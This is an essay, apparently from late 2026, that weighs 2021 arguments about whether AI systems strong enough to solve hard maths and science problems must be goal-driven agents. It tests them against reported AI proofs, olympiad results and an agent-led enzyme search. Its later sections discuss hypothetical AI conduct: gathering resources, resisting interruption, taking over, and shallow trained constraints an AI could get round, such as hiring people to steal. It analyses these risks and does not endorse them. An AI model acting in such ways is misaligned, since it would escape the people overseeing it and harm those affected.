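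It is less clear how Alpöge and Claude found the counterexample. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote that nothing about this was clear except the use of Claude. He showed how one could have found a counterexample with very elementary mathematics. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended the idea to every dimension above two, but the two-dimensional case is still open. We know more about how one follow-up result was found. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that someone told GPT-5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture also had a small counterexample. The model built one with no further help.

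### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest run produced OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity (internal friction), and $f$ is an outside force. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's answer is yes, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. Its solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. The terms in the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

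According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff started the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They used a model still in training and gave its agents a cached copy of the internet and tools for running code. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once. In 88 hours, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. The total was about 4,000 times what Claude used in its August work on the zeta function. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported that the effort cost millions of dollars.

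The staff steered the agents a good deal. They asked separate groups to prove and to disprove the claim. When about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others, and they switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The agents did get far more computing power as the work went on, but people gave it to them. OpenAI says it kept the agents isolated and monitored them throughout. These precautions made the run safer but less informative, since we can't tell what the agents would have done with an open connection.

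The run was bounded in the sense that matters for the classical claim, since it lasted under four days, took its goal from a prompt, and produced a proof. But it was very different from a model answering one question. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

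GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof from an AI so far, if it survives further scrutiny. A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, found that the Lean code and the 166-page paper don't match. For example, an estimate in Lemma 8.6 becomes a weaker statement in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two proofs.

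The prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. Alpöge and Buckmaster went further on 20 November with a 79-page paper claiming that the fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. By 25 November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, nobody outside their team had reported checking the paper, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof needs. Also on 20 November, Alpöge posted a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maynard told the New York Times he was 98 or 99 percent certain that it was correct.

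### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, many of them with Lean proofs. It is too early to say how many are right or interesting, but other mathematicians have started using them. *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026) builds on one manuscript's claimed proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Claude wrote up the paper and formalised it in Lean, and GPT audited it.

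On 26 October, OpenAI announced more proofs. They concerned the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a needle needs to turn around, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI also claimed to have proved half of another Millennium problem by showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists accepted the claim on 10 November. They checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean prove the right statement, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI hasn't released. The other half, the mass gap, remains open.

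### Are these systems shallow or deep?

The 2026 systems aren't shallow by the test that Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed in 2021. Nobody had solved these problems, so the systems couldn't have memorised the solutions, and applying number theory to a question about points in the plane is the sort of transfer that shallow patterns shouldn't allow.

But the results also look quite like the work of the shallow mind that Yudkowsky imagined tackling the ABC conjecture. A model that has read both fields can try a connection that few specialists would think of, and 10,000 agents can try a great many. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He saw no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guessed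 that its solution was a long way off.

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, tried to measure how human and machine proofs differ by comparing 96 projects from OpenAI's collection with mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, which people built. One measure was compression. A proof that uses the same ten-line argument five times could be shorter if it proved that argument once and then referred to it. The mathlib proofs achieve 73 percent of the compression available to them, and OpenAI's achieve 31 percent. Among proofs that don't call Lean's automatic tools, the figures were 86 and 55 percent. OpenAI's proofs also contain many unnecessary intermediate claims. Forty percent of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent in mathlib.

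A clumsy formal proof may come from a good idea, because Lean code is often a translation of an argument that the model had already found. Clumsy code is therefore weak evidence that the machines lack the eye for structure that makes human mathematics deep. Alpöge said of his own Lean proof that the code "is full of garbage". OpenAI's files also lacked the years of tidying that people had given mathlib. Aryal himself found that OpenAI's proofs were longer mostly because they used more automation.

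These systems probably fall somewhere between Yudkowsky's two categories, and putting them in either one is a problem for his view. If they are deep, then a system can use deep problem-solving patterns for days without showing any interest in the world beyond the problem. If they are shallow, then shallow patterns can settle a question that was open for about 90 years, when he had allowed only that they might prove a theorem mildly out of human reach. He could correctly reply that he never ruled this out, but then the distinction is less useful than he suggested for predicting which abilities will arrive together.

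### How the predictions score

Ngo's prediction that a prover could go far beyond human level without real-world goals has held up well so far. The 2026 systems have solved problems that experts couldn't, and none of the published accounts of these runs describes an agent pursuing anything outside its mathematics. But the evidence comes mainly from the companies, and "far beyond human level" still overstates what the systems can do. People chose the problems and redirected the agents, and neither mathematicians nor their chatbots have settled the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture. Ngo was also describing a system trained on theorems. A general model that behaves well while doing mathematics may be harder for his opponents to explain, since it knows about the world and could have been distracted by it.

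The situation that would have made Ngo less optimistic did not come about. Language models could do some reasoning after pretraining alone, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better through reinforcement learning on single questions with checkable answers, which is not a complex environment. AlphaProof also needed reinforcement learning, but its environment was Lean. The newest models are harder to judge, because OpenAI hasn't described how it trained the one that worked on Navier–Stokes, and training with tools and other agents may have contributed to its success. If it did, Ngo's reason for optimism applies to the first models that reasoned well but only partly to the best ones.

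Yudkowsky deserves credit for conceding as early as 2021 that a non-agentic prover was plausible, and because he did, nobody can cite a theorem prover as a refutation of his overall view. He was right about the design of AlphaProof but wrong that a GPT-style mathematician would need a framework like AlphaProof's, unless the system described as "one shot" actually used one. No one has reported that the model behind the unit distance proof used a separate tree search. A reasoning model can do some of the searching in its own text, so he may have been right that search was necessary but wrong about where it would happen.

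His doubt about larger networks is hard to judge. OpenAI released a GPT-6, but developers had by then added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so nobody tested size "alone". That they felt the need to add them supports him. The new systems also have dials, which supports him too. People can let a model reason for longer or run 10,000 copies at once, which is close to his description of longer loops on more processors. OpenAI turned these dials a long way up in September and got a proof. This is some evidence against expecting danger from the dial itself, although the isolation and monitoring may have helped.

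The Einstein-level worry remains untested. These systems are already better than any living mathematician on some problems, but Yudkowsky was talking about a general intelligence, and no system has that level of ability in all fields. He also gave no measure of "sufficiently superhuman", so a defender of his view can always say that the threshold is above today's systems. The evidence does rule out a low threshold within mathematics.

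Yudkowsky's reasons for fearing science more than mathematics look good, but mathematics has turned out to share some of the problems. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, and a mathematician can now publish a proof he doesn't fully understand. The models also contain knowledge of the real world, which Yudkowsky had hoped a pure prover could do without. His point about experiments still marks the clearest difference between the two fields. The Navier–Stokes agents could test an idea by running code, but a system looking for a drug needs someone to test it in the lab and eventually in patients.

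## The bet on olympiad gold

Two months after his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). He was arguing with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The IMO is a yearly contest for school students, who get three problems on each of two days and 4.5 hours per day to solve them. They must write full proofs, each worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42. The cutoff for gold varies with the difficulty of the problems, and roughly a tenth of contestants reach it.

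### A disagreement about speed

Christiano expected AI to change the economy dramatically over several years before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought AI might have modest effects until shortly before it became overwhelming. In November 2021 they looked for events that would be more likely under one view than the other. Yudkowsky said that the world economy doubling within four years, or somebody spending 10 trillion dollars to train one model, would fit Christiano's view better than his own. He offered theorem proving as an area where events might fit his own view better. He said he wouldn't be surprised by a burst of shocking results in 2023 and an olympiad gold in 2024, though he added that such events are very hard to predict.

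Christiano gave AI about a 1 percent chance of winning gold in 2024 and under 4 percent of doing so by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent by the end of 2025. Christiano then read through ten past contests while imagining a very impressive automatic prover. He thought gold was plausible in two of them, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold, so he raised his estimate to 8 percent. He later pointed out that he did this within a week and without any news about AI, so the revision came from what he learned about the exam and had little to do with forecasting AI.

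The bet wasn't about whether the winning system would have goals. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed optimistic about similar methods of theorem proving, and that the result wouldn't bear much on deep facts about intelligence. He didn't think it was a good test of gradual progress either, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make some surprising predictions too, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

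### The terms and the credit

The bet was on whether an AI that existed before the contest would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 2022 and 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. They used the conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold, except the requirement that developers release the system openly beforehand.

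Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem", and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that. The hardest would normally be problem 6, but Christiano would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. He made these exceptions because he thought programs could solve most olympiad geometry more or less mechanically, while combinatorics problems that need improvised solutions looked very hard for machines.

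To score the bet, he compared the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever happened, and counted each doubling as one bit of credit:

$$\text{gold: } \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 = 2^{1} \qquad\qquad \text{no gold: } \frac{1-0.08}{1-0.16} = \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 1.1 \approx 2^{1/8}$$

So a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit, and four years without one would earn Christiano an eighth of a bit. The stakes were small because both thought gold unlikely. By their own odds, Christiano could expect to gain $0.92 \times 0.13 - 0.08 \times 1 \approx 0.04$ bits and Yudkowsky about 0.05, so either would have needed 20 or more such bets to expect to gain one bit. When a commenter objected that people shouldn't double their trust in Yudkowsky over a question neither man had studied much, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

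He also wrote down how a gold would change his estimates. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, might rise from 25 to 40 percent. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to such AI, might rise from 30 to 50 percent. He would raise these estimates less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, and a bronze or silver wouldn't count at all.

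### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's Lean prover AlphaProof entered together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Christiano's terms allowed no partial credit, so the systems needed a fifth complete solution to reach the cutoff, rather than just one more point. They also broke the exam's conditions by taking days over some problems and relying on human help. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that people first translated the problems into formal language by hand.

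A year later, before the 2025 results, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and submit a single proof for each one, in either a formal language or ordinary prose. Nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems or report the best of a hundred attempts. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

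OpenAI and Google DeepMind then each solved the first five problems and scored 35, exactly the cutoff for gold. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said his company's model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded its answers. Google entered a version of Gemini Deep Think, a general-purpose model. According to The Express Tribune, it also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit.

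The companies used different graders. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified its results. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) called any such claim a misrepresentation at best, since consulting a few coordinators is very different from going through channels that all the officials endorse. It also argued that an arbiter outside the AI companies should set and publish the test conditions. But Dawn (2025) carried a statement released by Google in which the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions clear and precise. That makes Google's score hard to dispute, even if the word "officially" was too strong. OpenAI chose its own graders but published its proofs, so mathematicians could check them.

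Either result met Christiano's terms. The market closed in December 2025, and a commenter on his original post reported that it had resolved in favour of gold "with Paul confirming", which meant Yudkowsky had won his one bit.

It is less clear that Yudkowsky won the underlying argument. Christiano said in 2025 that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so the medal came early by his estimate. But its date is a poor measure of how abruptly the ability appeared. AI reached silver before gold, and neither result required a stagnant economy beforehand, so fast but steady progress would produce the same results.

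### The hardest problem

AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but this didn't count against Christiano's 4 percent forecast. Problem 6 was a functional equation, which asks for every function that satisfies some condition, and olympiads class these as algebra. Problem 3 was a combinatorics problem about a sequence in which each later term is the number of times the term before it has appeared. Under Christiano's rule, this made problem 3 the hardest that year, and Google's systems didn't solve it. They also took too long to qualify.

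In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, listed the subjects of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, along with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On his scale, 5 is easy for an olympiad and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem (2025) | Subject | Chen's rating | Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
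| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

Problem 6 was neither geometry nor algebra, so it counted as the hardest. Neither company's model found the right answer. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei said that OpenAI's model had produced no solution to it. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem therefore held for all four years. He was also largely right about where machines would struggle, though he had mostly pictured a traditional automatic prover winning gold in a year when four solutions were enough. Instead, language models won gold by writing solutions in prose, in a year that required five.

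AI solved the hardest problem one year after the bet ended. In July 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which is behind the social app RedNote, had each announced a perfect score of 42. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, as the first with a perfect score. A perfect score requires solving all six problems, so it includes whichever one Christiano's rule would have selected. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42.

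The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to answer within a time limit. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), the rules forbade people to give hints, edit answers or choose among several solutions. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to compare their computing power or number of attempts. Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the paper to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a score of 42 for each. These scores deserve less trust because AI agents based on Claude graded them, whereas IMO organisers graded the Huawei and Xiaohongshu entries, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

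### Epoch's case that the gold taught little

Epoch AI argued that the 2025 result was uninformative because the exam's difficulty was so uneven. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. In Chen's difficulty ratings, which go back to 2000, only one other year had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems reached 50. The models therefore solved problems that earlier systems could nearly handle and failed on one far harder than any a system had solved.

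Good evidence supports the first half of this. Google had announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. In an independent test on the 2025 IMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved the problem rated 25 in the best of four tries and got much of the credit for the two rated 15. Each try involved choosing among 32 of the model's own solutions, so this took far more computation than an ordinary question. The result also did not show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40 the year before.

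Epoch also looked at the proofs. Problem 3 was about functions $f$ on the positive integers for which $f(a)$ always divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$, and it asked how large $f(n)$ can be compared with $n$. The solution mostly involves trying obvious values. Setting $a = b = n$ shows that $f(n)$ divides $n^n$, since it divides the other term, $f(n)^{f(n)}$. In the main case, $f(r) = 1$ for every odd prime $r$. If $r$ divided $f(n)$, setting $a = n$ and $b = r$ would make $r$ divide $r^n - 1$, which is impossible because $r$ divides $r^n$. So $f(n)$ is always a power of 2, and a few more steps show that it is at most $4n$. Both companies' models used this approach, as most people would.

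Problem 1, which is about covering a triangle of points with lines, was easier for people but more awkward for the models. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this step in one sentence, but the models used paragraphs of algebra, probably because they couldn't picture it.

Epoch did credit the models with reliability. They had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five proofs, although no program could check their written arguments. Such reliability matters for any work where people can recognise a good answer but can't test it automatically.

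Epoch compares the gold medal with what AI could do two months earlier, but the relevant comparison for the bet is with what people expected in 2021. A result that is unsurprising given AI's recent abilities can still be very surprising by 2021 expectations. If anything, Epoch's evidence makes the gold look like part of a steady series of advances, which is closer to Christiano's picture of progress than to Yudkowsky's.

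### What other forecasters expected

Christiano's doubts were common in 2021. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an AI about an 8 percent chance of meeting the Grand Challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Metaculus also required the system to be public, so its forecasters may have thought an AI was somewhat more likely to have the ability by then. Wei, who later led the OpenAI effort, predicted that year that AI would score 30 percent by July 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems far easier than the IMO's, and he believed everyone else was too optimistic. Even after joining OpenAI, he thought a gold in 2025 was "really unlikely", he said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

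One commenter on Christiano's post did better with a forecast of 30 percent, which by the same arithmetic scores nearly two bits more than Christiano's and nearly one more than Yudkowsky's. His only argument was an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Manifold's traders also did better, with a price around 40 percent or above in early 2022. The price was 82 percent in May 2025 but had fallen to 45 percent in July, shortly before the results, so many traders still expected the attempt to miss the cutoff or break the terms.

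### The medal and the three versions of the claim

An olympiad gives a system almost no opportunity to gather resources or avoid interruption, the behaviors that the classical argument predicts. Contestants work alone, with an average of 90 minutes for each problem, and OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. A model with goals beyond the exam would probably have submitted the same proofs as a model without any.

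The medal refutes the crude claim that even olympiad proofs require a dangerous agent. It doesn't refute Barnett and Gillen's version, because an olympiad jury picks problems that it knows a teenager can solve. Citing the medal against Yudkowsky would be especially odd, because he had already conceded to Ngo that a theorem prover need not be a dangerous agent, and he then rated olympiad gold twice as likely as Christiano did.

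The olympiad results count slightly more against the default version of the prediction. Wei credited OpenAI's success to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per question, and said that the method wasn't specific to mathematics. Developers therefore reached gold with the kind of training they also use for other work, without special effort to make the solver harmless. But the model was harmless in a sealed exam, and the default version concerns harder problems.

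The horizon version predicts that a system will show little persistence beyond its task when the task is short and closed, and the published accounts describe none. This gives the horizon version very little support, because almost everyone else expected the same. Although AlphaProof was slow in 2024, the exam is still not a long-horizon task, since a skilled person needs only a few hours for these problems.

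## The claim that a strong enough plan is dangerous in itself

An olympiad proof is harmless to read, but people would act on a plan for curing cancer. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that plans good enough to solve very hard problems would tend to be dangerous whoever or whatever wrote them. If he is right, restricting an AI to giving advice, as Karnofsky proposed, removes much less of the danger than it seems to.

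### Ranking plans by how likely they are to work

Wentworth made the argument in a conversation about why Yudkowsky and Ngo had talked past each other the year before. The published version is the other participant's paraphrase. Wentworth imagined ranking every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it is to work. Most plans near the top would gather resources, because money, laboratories and influence help with almost any large project. Most would also rely on consequentialism in the AI sense, meaning something that chooses actions by their expected results.

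Wentworth thought that people would not accept most ways of gathering resources. It takes little information to describe a planner that pursues an outcome, but a great deal to describe everything people value, so a plan picked only for its chance of success is unlikely to respect all of those values by luck. He stressed that he was describing only the list of plans and hadn't mentioned an agent choosing or doing anything.

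Even a careful researcher who reads the plans to throw out the harmful ones may not be able to tell which ones are harmful, and may have to read a huge number before reaching a good one. Training the system to write plans that look reasonable might help, or it might produce harmful plans that look reasonable. Wentworth concluded that the problem comes from the difficulty of the search, though people look for it in the machine that makes decisions.

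Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Let $p$ be the share of plans that work, and $q$ the share of working plans that people would accept. If one bit of selection halves the number of candidates, finding a plan that is both takes

$$\log_2\frac{1}{pq} = \log_2\frac{1}{p} + \log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

bits. Suppose one plan in ten billion works, and one in a thousand of those is acceptable. The two terms are then about 33 bits and 10 bits. A planner that predicts results well can supply the 33, but its score doesn't measure acceptability, so people have to supply the 10. If they do it by reading plans for ten hours each, they should expect to spend 10,000 hours, or about five working years. The danger therefore depends mostly on $q$. Wentworth gave a reason to think that $q$ is small, but no estimate of it.

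### Plans that contain a planner

Soares added in a comment that reality is too large and unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. In biology, the choice of the next experiment depends on the result of the last one. If each experiment has three possible results and the project takes 30 experiments, a complete plan needs $3^{30}$ branches, or about 206 trillion. Any plan short enough to write down has to replace most of those branches with an instruction to look at the result and work out what to do next. Soares concluded that limiting an AI to writing plans doesn't settle whether it is safe, and that we also need to know what kind of thinking the plan calls for and why that thinking would lead to good results.

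A commenter who plays chess casually doubted that any written instructions could help a beginner beat even a decent player, because good play depends on calculating as the game goes on. He thought the best an adviser could do was list some trick openings and hope the opponent fell for one. Soares accepted that this is a matter of degree, and that people might be able to compress chess plans somewhat without including a full reasoner.

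However, the reasoner in a plan can be a person. A research proposal usually says which experiments to do first and leaves the rest to the scientists who will read the results. An AI could write excellent proposals like this that leave no decisions to a machine, but the scientists would still do much of the hard thinking, and the project could go only as fast as they did. Soares's comment is therefore a strong argument against expecting a list of instructions to replace scientists, but a weaker argument that useful plans must be dangerous.

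### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo asked what would happen if Wentworth's argument were about something other than curing cancer. He proposed a list of replacements:

- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis
- founding a billion-dollar company
- curing cancer
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the USA
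- solving the alignment problem
- taking over the galaxy

He thought the argument clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis. He was willing to suppose it worked for the galaxy. Since the argument has the same structure in each case, anyone who accepts it for cancer has to explain how cancer differs from chess.

One commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. A safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis because it is hard but isolated, whereas starting a huge company is hard and involves the real world at every step. This criterion is sensible, but it leaves open where the danger starts, which could be at tasks half as hard as curing cancer or ten times as hard.

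Ngo asked how much of an agent the first AI able to do each task would be. A very capable agent with bad goals would behave badly when given almost any task, so its behaviour tells us little about whether the task requires such an agent. Ngo hoped that early scientific AIs would be much better at science, relative to people, than at seizing power. Humans dominate the planet but haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might be able to prove such theorems before it could take over the planet.

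Another commenter gave an example of a very hard but harmless search. With unlimited computing power, someone could simulate every arrangement of up to 100 atoms and pick the smallest that works as an OR gate, a switch that turns on when either of its inputs is on. The same search over much larger arrangements could find one that contains a computer running an AI. So the danger depends partly on what the candidates can be, and not only on how many there are.

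The objection about selection was that a plan's rarity alone shouldn't matter. One commenter pointed out that finding a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan takes about 33, so they differ only in degree. The commenter argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can combine that ability with an optimiser. Another person replied that if judging a plan takes ten hours and one in 100 million is good, people would need about 100,000 years to find the first good one. The commenter answered that people can start by comparing bad plans and moving toward the better ones. Researchers had used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one.

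This is a good answer to the worry that working plans are rare. It doesn't help much if people can't recognise harm, because a plan whose harm is hidden would win the comparison. In the invented example above, comparisons make the 33 bits easy to get, but they supply the other 10 only if the judges can see what they would object to.

### Barnett and Gillen's defence

Barnett and Gillen gave the fullest defence of this family of arguments. They moved the claim from the plans to the machine that makes them, and limited it to AIs that could dramatically speed up large scientific projects. An AI that makes research 30 times faster, they point out, is doing about 97 percent of the work. They define a constraint $c$ by turning round their formula for a consequentialist goal:

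$$\mathrm{MI}(s_{t..t+k};\, c \mid a_{0..t},\, s_{0..t}) \le \epsilon$$

Once you know what the system did and what happened in the short term, you learn almost nothing more from later events about whether it kept the constraint.

Their main argument for expecting consequentialist goals is inductive. If an AI has overcome a hundred varied obstacles while pursuing a goal, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. For example, an AI that builds a fusion rocket has to design, test and refine one version after another, and it may also have to change steel suppliers when a batch fails its tests. People can predict that the AI will get past the next problem even though they can't list the problems in advance. To be useful for this kind of work, the AI has to be good at reaching the outcome despite such obstacles.

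This doesn't yet make the AI dangerous, because it may have constraints too, as Barnett and Gillen accept. The danger comes from constraints that are too shallow. An AI that must never say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. A rule against recognisable acts of killing wouldn't stop a determined murderer, which is why the law defines murder by its result, the killer's intent and what caused the death. Constraints that are hard to get around tend to be about outcomes, so they are as hard to specify as goals.

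Training may also put a constraint in the wrong place. In one of their examples, developers train an AI to make money honestly, catch it stealing from bank accounts and penalise it. It might learn to make money honestly, or it might learn to make money and separately to reject actions that look like stealing. Both versions behave identically in training, but the one with the separate filter could later hire people to steal for it. They also imagine a chess engine that has learned to keep its bishops far apart. This preference steers the search, but a deeper search may override it. Real networks don't always behave like this. Leela's habit of playing safe often overrode the sacrifices that its look-ahead had found.

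Barnett and Gillen also argue that an AI doing new science must learn as it goes, and mostly decide for itself what to learn. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, worked out how nerve cells carry signals after learning that some squid have nerve fibres large enough to take an electrode, which mattered only because they saw what experiment it made possible. A person who had to approve every step like this would slow the work down. If the person approved whatever the AI asked for, the AI would be directing its own learning, with slightly more protection against obviously harmful requests.

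Readers objected to several steps. One found the separate filter speculative, and one of the pair replied that people often have filters like this, such as habits they don't endorse and the urge to breathe in while holding their breath. Another pointed out that goals can refer to concepts that the AI refines through later feedback, so a constraint needn't stay as crude as it was in early training. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the AI would want the feedback.

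The most relevant objection here was that a system could choose its outputs for their scientific value without considering their effect on the world, much as a chess engine chooses moves. The reply was that it is extremely hard to keep an AI capable of science inside such a closed domain, and that even an AI that only wanted to run certain computations might act in the world to get more computers. The Riemann story raises the same concern, and there was some evidence about it by the end of 2026.

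### The list by December 2026

Chess engines passed the first test decades ago, and this was safe because chess is a closed domain. Language models write poems on request, but people don't agree on how to tell whether a poem is as good as Shakespeare's.

Alpöge's November proof settled the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the day after he announced it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge and Claude developed the proof over about six weeks, and it has about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. He chose which avenues to explore while Claude proposed and developed arguments, and he said Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)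 adds that he moved the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

So Ngo was right about the Riemann hypothesis. The published accounts describe no attempt by Claude to get computing power it hadn't been given, although they rely heavily on Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. The proof is a bigger problem for Barnett and Gillen, who count proving Fermat's Last Theorem as a hard task. One of their readers commented that, given the Riemann result, it had been a mistake to focus on the danger of AIs doing novel science. They could reply that Alpöge supplied some of the direction, which made him the human in the loop they describe. But they expected a human in the loop to slow research dramatically, and six weeks is very fast for a problem that had been open for 167 years.

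The rest of the list is mostly untested. There is no well-documented case of an AI founding a billion-dollar company itself, rather than helping people found one, and nothing close to the larger company or the two takeovers. Nobody has solved alignment. Barnett and Gillen expect a solution to require new mathematics, large experiments and complicated engineering, and so far the strongest evidence that AI can do such work unaided is in mathematics. On cancer, AI has begun to do some of the preliminary science.

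### The enzyme search

In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Jonah Cool, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, saw AI agents as a way to take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the important discoveries. On 23 September the company claimed a discovery for Claude, saying in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that the model worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system, first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA, that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

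*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours, found about 3,500 candidate systems, chose 20 and wrote a detailed report on each. One agent was reading raw DNA when it noticed a repeating pattern beside one of the enzymes. It recognised the resemblance to CRISPR, counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions of them.

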